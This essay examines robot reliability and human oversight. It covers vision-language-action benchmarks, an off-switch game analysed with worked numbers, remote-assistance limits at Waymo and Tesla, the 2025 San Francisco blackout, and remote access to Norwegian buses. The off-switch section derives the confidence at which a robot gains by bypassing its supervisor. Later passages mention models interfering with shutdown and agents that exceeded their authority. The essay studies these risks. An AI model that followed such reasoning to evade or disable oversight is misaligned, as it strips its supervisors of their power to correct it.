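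Researchers tested this repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 on vision-language-action models, the networks that turn images and an instruction into movement. Many used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one feature of the scene at a time. One well-known model, π0, succeeded in 94% of ordinary trials, but in only 16% when the camera viewpoint changed and 7% when the arm started in a different pose. It still succeeded in 80% when the lighting changed.

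The researchers then removed the instruction, and on one group of tasks a model called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without it. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success dropped almost to zero, and the models still tended to go for the original object. This is a clear failure of the tracking condition. An ordinary test would have missed it, because a robot that always fetches the soup appears to follow instructions when the test only asks for soup.

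A year later the gap had narrowed but not closed. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 40 simulated tasks under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed trials and 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, reducing success rates to a third of normal on average. A delay between command and movement cut them by about half. Two models both scored 95% without disturbance, but one scored 57% under disturbance and the other 50%, so a buyer who compared only the undisturbed scores would have had no reason to prefer either.

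Some newer models do better, but the weak points have stayed much the same. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that, with no extra training, achieved 80% success under the LIBERO-Plus disturbances, compared with 97% without them. Across six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success averaged 95% under changed lighting but only 58% under camera changes and 60% under changes to the robot. A plausible reason is that a new camera angle changes how an object's position in the image relates to where the arm must go, whereas dimmer light does not.

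Training on a wider range of data seems to make a robot less sensitive to changes in how things look. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5, a model first trained on a large amount of web data, with ACT, a smaller model trained only on the tasks in the test. Visual changes lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 percentage points and π0.5's by only 8 to 10. But rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered π0.5's success rate by 19 to 24 points. ACT's rate barely fell, probably because ACT did not use the words. π0.5 also did worse than ACT on the original tasks, so a developer who chose it for its robustness to visual changes would give up some skill.

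Most of these results come from simulation. Morgan and colleagues repeated part of their work on a real arm and found that simulation predicted actual success rates only roughly, but was better at predicting how much each disturbance mattered. Models have generally done worse in tests on physical robots. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reported that the best of ten models completed 12.8% of trials across 18 real tasks. Expert humans steering the same kinds of arm remotely completed all of them, so the hardware was capable of the tasks.

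In the largest field test, *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 5,699 paired comparisons between September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They tested eight systems, including GPT-6 Astra and two other general-purpose models. Without training on the particular task, no system exceeded 13% success in any of six categories, such as stacking objects or opening and closing them. Across all systems, the success rate was 31% on the tasks evaluators rated easiest and 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

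Nguyen and colleagues then gave five of the models 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, recorded at the test site with the same robot. After this training, the best model on each of three types of robot arm succeeded in 82%, 84% and 94% of trials. No model completed any task on a humanoid robot. A trained model could also do well on one task and fail completely at another. One model opened a drawer every time but never got a marker into its holder, while another put the marker away in 88% of trials but never opened the drawer. The evaluators had to stop two of the trained models partway through a task for safety reasons, one of them after a single attempt.

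GPT-6 Astra completed 82% of RoboDojo's simulated tasks, compared with 9% for the best model in July, after studying demonstrations and with up to ten times the usual number of steps. But it spent an average of 55 minutes computing on tasks that normally allow 8 to 76 seconds of motion, and the simulation was paused while it computed. In the simulated flat, where time kept running, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but it took about 90 seconds to do so, and by then the egg had charred.

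One can fairly object that most of these failures are failures of skill. A robot that drops a cup is still under human control, and engineers can address the problem by collecting demonstrations where the robot will work, keeping it there, and testing it before deployment. The results after 100 demonstrations support this. The objection seems stronger for a factory, whose owner can fix the lighting and bolt down the camera, than for a pavement, where roadworks or a new bus shelter can change the conditions overnight. A robot also needs to detect a problem before it can stop or call for help, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that Astra often struggled to verify whether it had succeeded. Even a 94% success rate means about one failure in every 16 attempts, which would be too many for a robot crossing roads, though tolerable for one stacking cups.

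### Robots that meet other robots, and markets

A street might become blocked even if every robot in it behaves as its own designers intended. Developers design and test their own machines, but when machines from several developers meet, the outcome depends on how they interact, which none of the developers designed and probably none tested. If the machines also adapt to one another, their interactions keep changing after testing ends.

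*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that such meetings will become common, partly because systems that act and adapt by themselves will have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop. An operator who keeps a person in charge of every encounter may lose business to one who doesn't.

Two delivery robots from rival companies might meet on a narrow pavement. Each is programmed to give way by reversing two metres, waiting five seconds and trying again whenever something blocks its path. Because both do this at the same time, they keep meeting indefinitely. Someone in a wheelchair behind them cannot get past, although neither robot is faulty and either would have given way to a pedestrian.

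Markets can produce the same kind of result. Suppose two robotaxi companies let software set their fares. Company A always charges 1% less than company B to win customers, while company B always charges 10% more than company A because its cars are more comfortable. Each round of adjustments multiplies fares by 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089. After ten rounds, fares have more than doubled, even though there is no shortage of cars and nobody decided to double fares. If the companies also send their cars wherever fares are highest, the cars will crowd into one district and leave another without any.

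I made up both cases, and both are easy to fix. A random waiting time would separate the robots, and a price ceiling would limit the fares. Human drivers also create traffic jams that nobody designed, and few people conclude that the drivers are out of control. So the argument must also rest on the possibility that nobody is in a position to make the fix. Company A cannot inspect or rewrite company B's software, and may not even know what rule it follows. If harm results, there may be a responsibility gap, unless both companies should have foreseen it.

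This argument rests mostly on predictions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists interactions between AI systems as a risk and mentions failures that cascade from one system to the next. One anonymous expert feared that people would lose track of millions of agents whose collective behaviour no one foresaw. Another comment described such interactions more as a catalyst for other risks than as a separate risk. That seems about right for robots at present, since two robots with poor vision are more dangerous together than apart, but their poor vision is the first problem to fix.

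### The off-switch game

The remaining argument is the most controversial, because it gives the robot a reason to work against its supervisors:

1. A goal-directed robot chooses the action that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. A robot that someone has switched off can do nothing further for its goal.
3. A sufficiently capable robot can foresee that someone may switch it off, and may have some means of preventing it.
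4. So it has a reason to prevent it, unless something in its goal or its estimates counts against doing so.

A robot could try to preserve itself even if nobody gave it a fear of death. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation would be a useful step towards almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later summarised the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's goal so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. The best they could achieve was a machine that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

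Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for something better than indifference. Their game has one robot and one human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but does not know for certain what that is. It moves first, and can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing a proposed action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game in which chance first draws the value of the action and only the human sees it.

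Take a hospital robot that could bring medicines sooner by cutting through a busy ward. Suppose the short cut is worth +10 with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 it is worth −20, because the robot gets in the way of an emergency. The nurse can see which is the case and the robot can't. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

Switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers to a nurse who never makes mistakes, she allows the short cut when it is good and stops the robot when it is bad, so the expected value is

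0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring to the nurse is therefore the best option by a wide margin. Although the robot has no special respect for nurses, its own aim gives it a reason to defer, because her decision carries information it lacks.

Now suppose the nurse errs with probability e, whichever case she faces. She lets a good short cut go ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

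0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e.

The value of deferring to the nurse stays above zero until her error rate, e, reaches 3/7, or about 43%. If she is wrong half the time, her decisions are no better than chance and deferring to her is worth −1, so the robot would do better to switch itself off.

The result changes if the robot is certain that the short cut is good, meaning that its software gives the +10 a probability of 1. By its estimate, acting at once is now worth 10. Deferring to a perfect nurse is also worth 10, because she would allow the short cut, so the robot gains nothing by deferring. If she errs with probability e, deferring is worth 10 × (1 − e), which is 10e less than acting at once. This table gives the values for both robots, and its last column assumes a nurse who errs one time in ten.

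| Robot's estimate | Act at once | Switch off | Defer, perfect nurse | Defer, nurse errs 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance that the short cut is good | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Certain that the short cut is good | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

A robot need not be completely certain for this to happen. Let p be the probability it gives to the short cut being good. Compared with acting at once, deferring gains 20 whenever the nurse correctly stops a bad short cut, and loses 10 whenever she wrongly stops a good one. So deferring is better only if

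20 × (1 − p) × (1 − e) > 10 × p × e.

If a nurse errs one time in ten, the robot does better by its own estimate to bypass her once its confidence, p, exceeds about 95%. If she errs one time in a hundred, the threshold rises to 99.5%. Anything that makes supervisors less accurate, such as having too many robots to watch, lowers the confidence at which a robot has reason to ignore them.

The robot that is certain may be wrong. If the true odds are still 60 to 40, it earns the hospital −2 on average by acting, whereas deferring even to the imperfect nurse would have earned 4.6. The robot cannot discover this from its own estimates, so the danger in the game comes from overconfidence rather than hostility.

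Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring to the human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be harmful. If the robot is certain whether the action is good, deferring is optimal only if the human makes no mistakes. They accept that bypassing a human is sometimes right. For example, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

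The obvious remedy is to build robots that are unsure of themselves, but a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss gets steeper as it has more actions to choose from. In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With another source available, the robot might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. The result also depends on the robot aiming at the human's good. If its goal were simply to deliver medicines, a nurse reaching for the switch would give it no information about that goal, so it would have no reason to defer to her.

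### Narrow machines and software agents

Some sceptics reply that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs one into it. This is nearly right about the robots now at work, though probably not true of every possible machine, for the reason Omohundro gives. A Starship robot, for example, decides whether to cross a road, but nothing known about its software suggests that it has a goal of staying on or makes plans that take its off switch into account. It also has no hand with which to disable the switch.

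Most robots also have narrow tasks, and many have hard limits on force and speed. If the motor controller or a separate safety circuit enforces a limit, it holds whatever the neural network outputs. A pavement robot limited to 4 mph in this way won't go faster because of a badly chosen objective, an odd camera angle or a conflict with another robot. These limits protect people less well when a robot causes harm by standing still, such as by blocking a ramp, and they are of little use on a robotaxi, which has to be fast and heavy to do its job.

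The sceptics' case is weaker for robots that take their movements from general-purpose models. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) describes how Astra generated numerical commands for robots directly, whereas earlier language models had mostly made plans for other software to carry out. Such a model can at least represent the possibility that someone will switch it off. Researchers have reported some language models interfering with shutdown in experiments. Others have shown that attackers can sometimes get language-driven robots to carry out harmful instructions, though the unwanted purpose there comes from a person.

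In the 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority, the agents got into computer systems that nobody had authorised them to enter, and no robot was involved. The incidents still show that a capable model working on a task can get round a restriction without being told to, and that experienced developers can misjudge how well they have confined it. Both are good reasons to doubt that a robot maker can keep a general-purpose model in bounds with written instructions alone.

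They do not show that robots behave this way, or that the agents wanted to keep running. An agent may break a rule because that is a quick way to finish the job, which fits the argument about incomplete objectives at least as well as it fits the off-switch game. A software agent can also try to get around a restriction thousands of times in an hour without anyone noticing, whereas a robot has to make its attempts one at a time, in view of whoever is in the room. In the tests on a real humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run deliberating, which would give a bystander plenty of time to cut the power.

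A more realistic link between the incidents and robots may be the computers that manage fleets. An agent that got into a system for distributing software upgrades could in principle change the behaviour of a whole fleet overnight, even if no robot had a goal of its own. I know of no case where this has happened, but a speed limit that exists only in software would not prevent it.

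## Why human supervision weakens as robots multiply and speed up

Even a robot that never resists correction needs a person who is able to correct it. The nurse in the off-switch game had one robot and could take as long as she liked. People who supervise commercial fleets each have dozens of fast-moving machines. Their control is limited by the time they have to decide, the attention they can give to a machine that rarely fails, and the number of robots that need them at once.

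### Seconds and metres

A car at 35 mph covers about 16 metres a second. If a remote supervisor takes five seconds to look at the picture, understand it and respond, the car travels nearly 80 metres in that time. A faster connection would hardly help, because the person accounts for most of the delay. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that a signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds one way between its cars and its American assistance centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. At 35 mph, a car travels about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds.

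Companies therefore don't rely on remote staff to prevent crashes. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its trucks must remain safe even if no remote specialist answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

Waymo's letter to Markey describes its assistants' work as advice. They do not watch any car continuously. When a situation is ambiguous, the car's software sends a request, and an available assistant replies, usually within seconds. The software sometimes sends a request even when it could proceed without help, and it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. The assistant might check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, but the software keeps control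 of the car and can reject the suggestion. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. A specially trained agent can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of the letter nobody had used it outside training.

The letter also says that these requests are not designed to help avoid collisions in real time. For example, the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining a crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car injured a student who was on foot, though not seriously. It says the remote assistant called the emergency services after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb. Any control over the impact itself had to come from the software and the people who built it.

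An autonomous car can give its human supervisor more time by stopping and waiting for an answer. This works only if the car's software detects that something is wrong, the car can safely stay where it stops, and somebody is free to reply.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of attention in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, and they lose skills they don't practise. So a more reliable machine tends to have a less prepared supervisor, who must take over in the unusual conditions the machine couldn't handle.

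People also tend to trust automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. Suppose 99 in 100 of the routes a robot proposes are fine. A supervisor who approves every route without looking will be right 99% of the time, and her employer may struggle to tell her from a careful colleague. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, told Markey that its assistants approve some driving choices that the vehicle proposes, so this bias could affect their work.

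Waymo's arrangement avoids part of Bainbridge's problem, because nobody has to watch an uneventful screen. But an assistant comes to each scene without having seen what led up to it. The arrangement also misses mistakes that the software makes with high confidence, because the car then sends no request for help.

On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car sent a question to a remote human assistant, who answered it incorrectly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. After three other vehicles passed the bus, the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth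 vehicle passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another vehicle followed it. Nobody was hurt.

The car stopped correctly and then followed a human assistant's wrong answer, which is the reverse of automation bias. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant gave that answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so the mistake was not unique to robotaxis. But a month earlier, Waymo had told regulators that it was updating the software of 3,067 vehicles because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. Better software may have made the car stop, but it did not keep the car stopped after the assistant answered wrongly.

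Waymo's main safeguard against bad advice is that the car can reject it. This probably works well for advice the car can check. In the letter's example, a car delays taking a suggested path because it has detected a cyclist about to enter that path. But in the school bus case, the software asked about the signals because it was unsure of them, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That doubt seems justified, at least for mistakes of fact.

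### Twenty assistants and a thousand cars

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars and 20 remote assistants illustrates the limit on simultaneous demand. On an ordinary day, each car needs help once every two hours, and each request takes one minute. That makes about 500 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep roughly 8 assistants busy, so a car almost never has to wait.

Then a city-wide fault makes each car need help after every ten minutes of driving. The assistants can clear 20 requests a minute, or 1,200 an hour. If M cars are moving, they send M/10 requests a minute. The fleet settles down when requests arrive as fast as the assistants clear them:

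M/10 = 20, so M = 200.

Only 200 of the 1,000 cars are moving. Assistants are helping another 20, and the remaining 780 are waiting. The assistants help 20 cars a minute, so a car that joins the queue waits 39 minutes for one minute of help, drives for ten minutes, and joins the queue again.

The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Driving time between requests | Assistants busy | Cars moving | Typical wait |
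|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | about 990 | almost none |
| 1 hour | 16 | about 980 | a few seconds |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 600 | 19 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 200 | 39 minutes |

All 20 assistants are busy once each car requests help about every 49 minutes, and any further increase in requests adds to the queue. When the rate doubles from one request every two hours to one every hour, passengers notice nothing, and a manager might conclude that the team has plenty of spare capacity. When it doubles again, 400 cars come to a halt. If the fault makes each car request help at random, on average once every ten minutes, about half the fleet will be standing still within ten minutes.

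The company could avoid the queue by having 91 assistants on duty, but 83 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Few companies would pay for that, and they can't hire and train people during the emergency.

The model leaves out some things that would make matters worse. In an emergency, a request may well take two minutes instead of one, which would halve the number of moving cars to 100. Stopped cars also get in the way of others. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, noted that images from a real failure in San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking one another. Someone might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if assistants deal with each car separately. On the other hand, the model also leaves out that real cars resolve many of their own requests while they wait.

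The ratio of 50 cars to one assistant is plausible. In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each, although not every car is on the road at once and not every assistant can handle every request. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it isn't material to judging how well its system performs. That argument has some merit, because a cautious car will request help more often than a reckless one. But people outside the company need to know the rate, especially during an emergency, to work out whether 70 assistants are enough.

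### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood waiting on streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. The invented fleet also copes with moderate increases in demand and then fails abruptly.

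GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site retelling a Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026. It was probably counting stops rather than cars, because *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* put the number of Waymo vehicles operating in the city at 800 to 1,000. That would mean roughly two long stops per car on average.

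Somebody had to go and move the car by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's first responders did this at least twice. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. The head of the city's emergency department said that Waymo had put her dispatchers on hold for long periods, though Futurism's *Beta Tested* describes the 31 calls as unanswered. At the hearing, Waymo blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow assistance. A firefighter beside a stalled car could see what it needed to do but could not reach anyone who could move it.

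The published figures don't show how much of the trouble overloaded assistants caused. Some may have come from ordinary congestion or from mobile networks that failed along with the power. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car. Both figures would help settle the question.

Waymo responded by sending its cars more information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company thus relieved its overloaded supervisors partly by having the cars consult them less. This may well be right, since most of the confirmations were probably unnecessary, but it transfers those decisions from the assistants to the software. It also prepares the fleet specifically for power cuts. Waymo cars were again part of a traffic jam on 4 July 2026, during the city's holiday celebrations, according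 to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

Many robotaxis have also stopped in Wuhan, China. Cars that share software and a network can stop together even without a power cut, and if the fault lies in their link to the human assistants, adding more assistants will not get them moving.

### Driving from a distance

Tesla gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. In a letter to Markey, Tesla said that its operators can change a robotaxi's path and nudge it forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can take over a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla argues that this gets a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to arrive on foot. That might have spared San Francisco some of its 63 retrievals.

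Remote driving occupies one person for as long as the car is moving, which lengthens the queue, and it is more sensitive to delay. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and Tesla did not give the senator its delay figures. The low speed limit reduces the danger, since a car at 10 mph travels only about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

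Tesla robotaxis have crashed while remote operators were driving them. These crashes are hard to interpret because Tesla has not published how often its operators take over. A couple of crashes in fifty takeovers would be alarming, while the same number in fifty thousand would suggest that the method works. In its letter, Tesla does not answer the senator's questions about how often operators take over or about crashes in which remote assistance played a part. Even with both numbers, a fair comparison would have to account for operators taking over only when the car is already in difficulty.

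### The nearest human

When a supervised machine fails, there is usually a person close by to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation that built it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the startled pilots had to fly by hand. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots.

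In a moral crumple zone, unlike in a responsibility gap, people do find somebody to blame, but unfairly. Because they think they have the culprit, they may stop looking for the designers and managers who made the error likely. Longo describes how organisations can unintentionally produce this result by turning legal duties into prompts on an operator's screen. The operator remains formally responsible but no longer has any practical chance to interrupt the system or disagree with it.

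The Austin assistant is an obvious candidate for blame. Waymo told Markey that it instantly decertifies assistants who make mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. It also measures their speed and accuracy, which may encourage haste. Markey asks in his report whether the assistant held an American driving licence. That seems unlikely to explain the mistake, because the assistant was in Michigan and the Waymo staff who hold foreign licences are in the Philippines. It would be more useful to know what the assistant could see, how many requests they had handled that hour, and why one mistaken word was enough to send a car past a school bus.

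But people can also use the idea to excuse too much. Someone who clearly saw flashing red lights, had plenty of time, and still answered "No" is responsible for that mistake. Whether blame is fair depends on whether the person had the time, information and authority to do better, and on who decided how much of each they got. If a company assigns 50 cars to an assistant who can properly supervise only 20, the company bears most of the responsibility for what the assistant misses.

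### Supervising the fleet instead of the robot

Arguably, nobody needs to supervise every movement. People can decide where the robots may go, in what weather, at what hours and in what numbers, and leave the rest to software. The theory of tracking and tracing allows this because it does not require a human in the loop.

In the invented fleet, 20 assistants can properly look after 220 cars during the fault, with 200 moving and 20 receiving help. If a manager takes the other 780 off the road as soon as the fault begins, the same number of cars are moving as in the jammed fleet, so passengers lose nothing, but the 780 are parked at the kerb instead of standing in junctions. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it does something similar. It monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis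 available.

The manager also has a time limit, though she has minutes where the assistant had seconds. In the invented fleet, she must act within about ten minutes, before half the cars are stuck. She also needs the cars to be able to park without help. In San Francisco, stopped cars held up the ambulance, even though stopping is often treated as the safe choice for a robot.

Waymo has had several chances to use limits of this kind during floods. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, then had to pause service in Atlanta when another car drove into a flooded road there. In November it paused service in San Francisco after several cars had blocked junctions in heavy rain. Each time, people at the company controlled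 the whole fleet, but only after cars had got into trouble. Forecasters usually predict heavy rain, so the company could decide beforehand how much rain should take the cars off the road. It can't plan for a substation fire in this way, so it needs spare assistants or cars that can clear a junction unaided.

Limits also cover only the dangers people have anticipated. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared to handle. A limit can also be badly chosen, as in the West Point scenario, where a rule about location gave the drone a reason to hurry.

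People who supervise robots by setting limits on them keep control when a different limit would have prevented the harm and they had the knowledge and authority to choose it. A manager who knows that her cars mishandle floods and keeps them in the depot during a storm is controlling them without driving them. If she doesn't know that the cars also misjudge school buses, she has no reason to keep them off school-bus routes, even though she could. When a car then misjudges a bus on a clear morning in an area she approved, the decision was left to the software, even if the arrangement is called "human oversight".

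San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had a better view of the city's emergency than any remote assistant, but he could not withdraw Waymo's cars himself, and the decision to stop them was the company's. GSMinfo reports that he struggled to reach Waymo at first, then wrote to its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, to demand that it suspend service, which it did. Waymo says it paused service when officials were urging residents to stay off the streets.

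## Developer control, public control and the gap between them

Waymo's control over its cars can be compared with San Francisco's by how far each can set the cars' behaviour in advance, see what they do, change how they behave, and stop them. A developer controls a robot to the extent that it holds these four powers through design, training, updates, remote access or terms of use. The public controls a robot to the extent that the people the robot affects hold the same powers through legislatures, courts, regulators and local authorities.

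A power is of little use if its holder must first ask permission from the party it is meant to restrain, or if the power takes effect too late. The powers also depend on one another. Someone who can stop a robot but can't see what it is doing won't know when it needs stopping, like Wiener's supervisor.

### An update in the kitchen

Imagine a household robot that clears the table and washes up. Its owner, a retired man, has complained that it is slow, as have many other owners. One night the developer sends every robot an update that raises the top speed of its arm from 0.5 to 0.8 metres a second. The next day the man's granddaughter reaches for a cup 40 centimetres in front of the moving arm. She has 0.5 seconds to pull her hand away, instead of the 0.8 seconds she would have had under the old software.

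| Power | Developer | Owner | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set beforehand | Chooses the training and the speed limit | Chooses the tasks and the hours | Can cap the speed by law before the sale |
| See | Receives records from every home | Sees one robot, but not its software | Sees what the law makes the developer disclose |
| Change | Can update every robot overnight | Can adjust the settings on offer | Can order an update, usually after an investigation |
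| Stop | May be able to disable robots remotely | Can switch off his own robot at once | Can order a recall or ban sales |

The developer is much better placed than the others to see what the robot does and to change its behaviour. The owner can stop the robot sooner than anyone else, but he may have no reason to, because he can't tell from anything in the kitchen that it was updated. The granddaughter did not buy the robot or accept its terms of use. She depends on public control to protect her interests if the owner and the developer don't.

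Developer control and public control are compatible. If a regulator orders the developer to restore the old limit and the developer does so overnight, both have exercised control, and the public has benefited because the developer can change the robots in every kitchen. A gap exists when the developer can do something to the robots that no public body can find out about, forbid or reverse in time.

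### Governments and the public

Control by a government's executive, meaning its ministers and the agencies, police and armed forces under them, counts as public control only so far as legislatures, courts and voters can correct it. The two are easy to confuse because the public has to act mostly through officials. The executive could hold all four powers over a robot while the people living with it held none. If a ministry secretly obtained access to the cameras of every household robot, for example, the public would be worse off even though the government could see more.

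Late amendments to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers new powers to restrict risky technology suppliers, according to *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026). Parliament decides whether to grant such powers, but a minister then decides each case. How public that control is depends on whether ministers must give reasons and whether a court can overturn the decision. Public control can still allow quick decisions. For example, a mayor could have the power to halt robotaxis during a blackout but have to justify using it to a court the following week.

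A government can also act through a developer. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, describe the worry that Norway's imported electric buses might stop working if the manufacturer and its digital suppliers were on the opposite side from Norway in an international crisis. If a government can order a developer to use its powers over the robots, developer control becomes a form of executive control, and Norwegian voters could not vote that foreign government out. Governments may also press developers at home to lift limits on use, as in the litigation between the American government and the AI developer Anthropic over military use. A government's victory in such a dispute would not necessarily serve the public, especially if the robots were armed and could help the government stay in power.

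### Why control might end up with developers

The case for expecting developers to hold most of the control rests on five claims:

- Developers alone know their systems well enough to predict and explain them.
- They keep a channel for updates after the sale.
- One change through that channel alters a whole fleet.
- Few firms can afford the data and computing that capable robots need.
- Legislators act after robots are already in use, when altering them has become expensive.

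A developer's knowledge of its robots, its ability to update them and its fleets would explain why it has more control over them than anyone else. The cost of data and computing would limit the number of developers, and the timing of legislation would keep the public from gaining as much control as they have.

Developers of learned systems often don't know what they have built, and outside researchers were the ones who found that some robot models ignored their instructions. But developers do have the records from every machine and the right to keep others out. Breivik and Tjomsland point out that the manufacturer runs the update process for modern buses, encrypts it and protects it as intellectual property, so people in Norway can no longer tell what a vehicle can do. Outsiders can learn some of this by testing, but testing takes time and money, and the next update may make the results out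 of date.

### A bus inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county, tested two electric buses in a chamber inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Both have human drivers, so neither is an autonomous robot, but the test is some of the best public evidence on what a manufacturer can still access after selling a vehicle.

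Yutong's bus could receive software updates over the air, while VDL's could not. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics, and could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop a bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures.

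Some coverage went further than Ruter did. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test had shown that the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely, but Ruter had inferred that possibility from the access it found. There was also no evidence that Yutong had interfered with a bus. According to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), the access was not concealed as one would expect of a hidden backdoor.

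Yutong replied that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that they affect comfort, the interface and diagnostics, not the control of the vehicle (Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). Part of the disagreement may be over what "remote control" means. If it means steering, the two sides agree, since the Norwegian findings did not include any ability to steer a bus remotely. On the battery, Yutong describes what it does with its access, while Ruter describes what that access would allow. Yutong's promise to ask for approval is useful, but the operator needs a way to enforce it.

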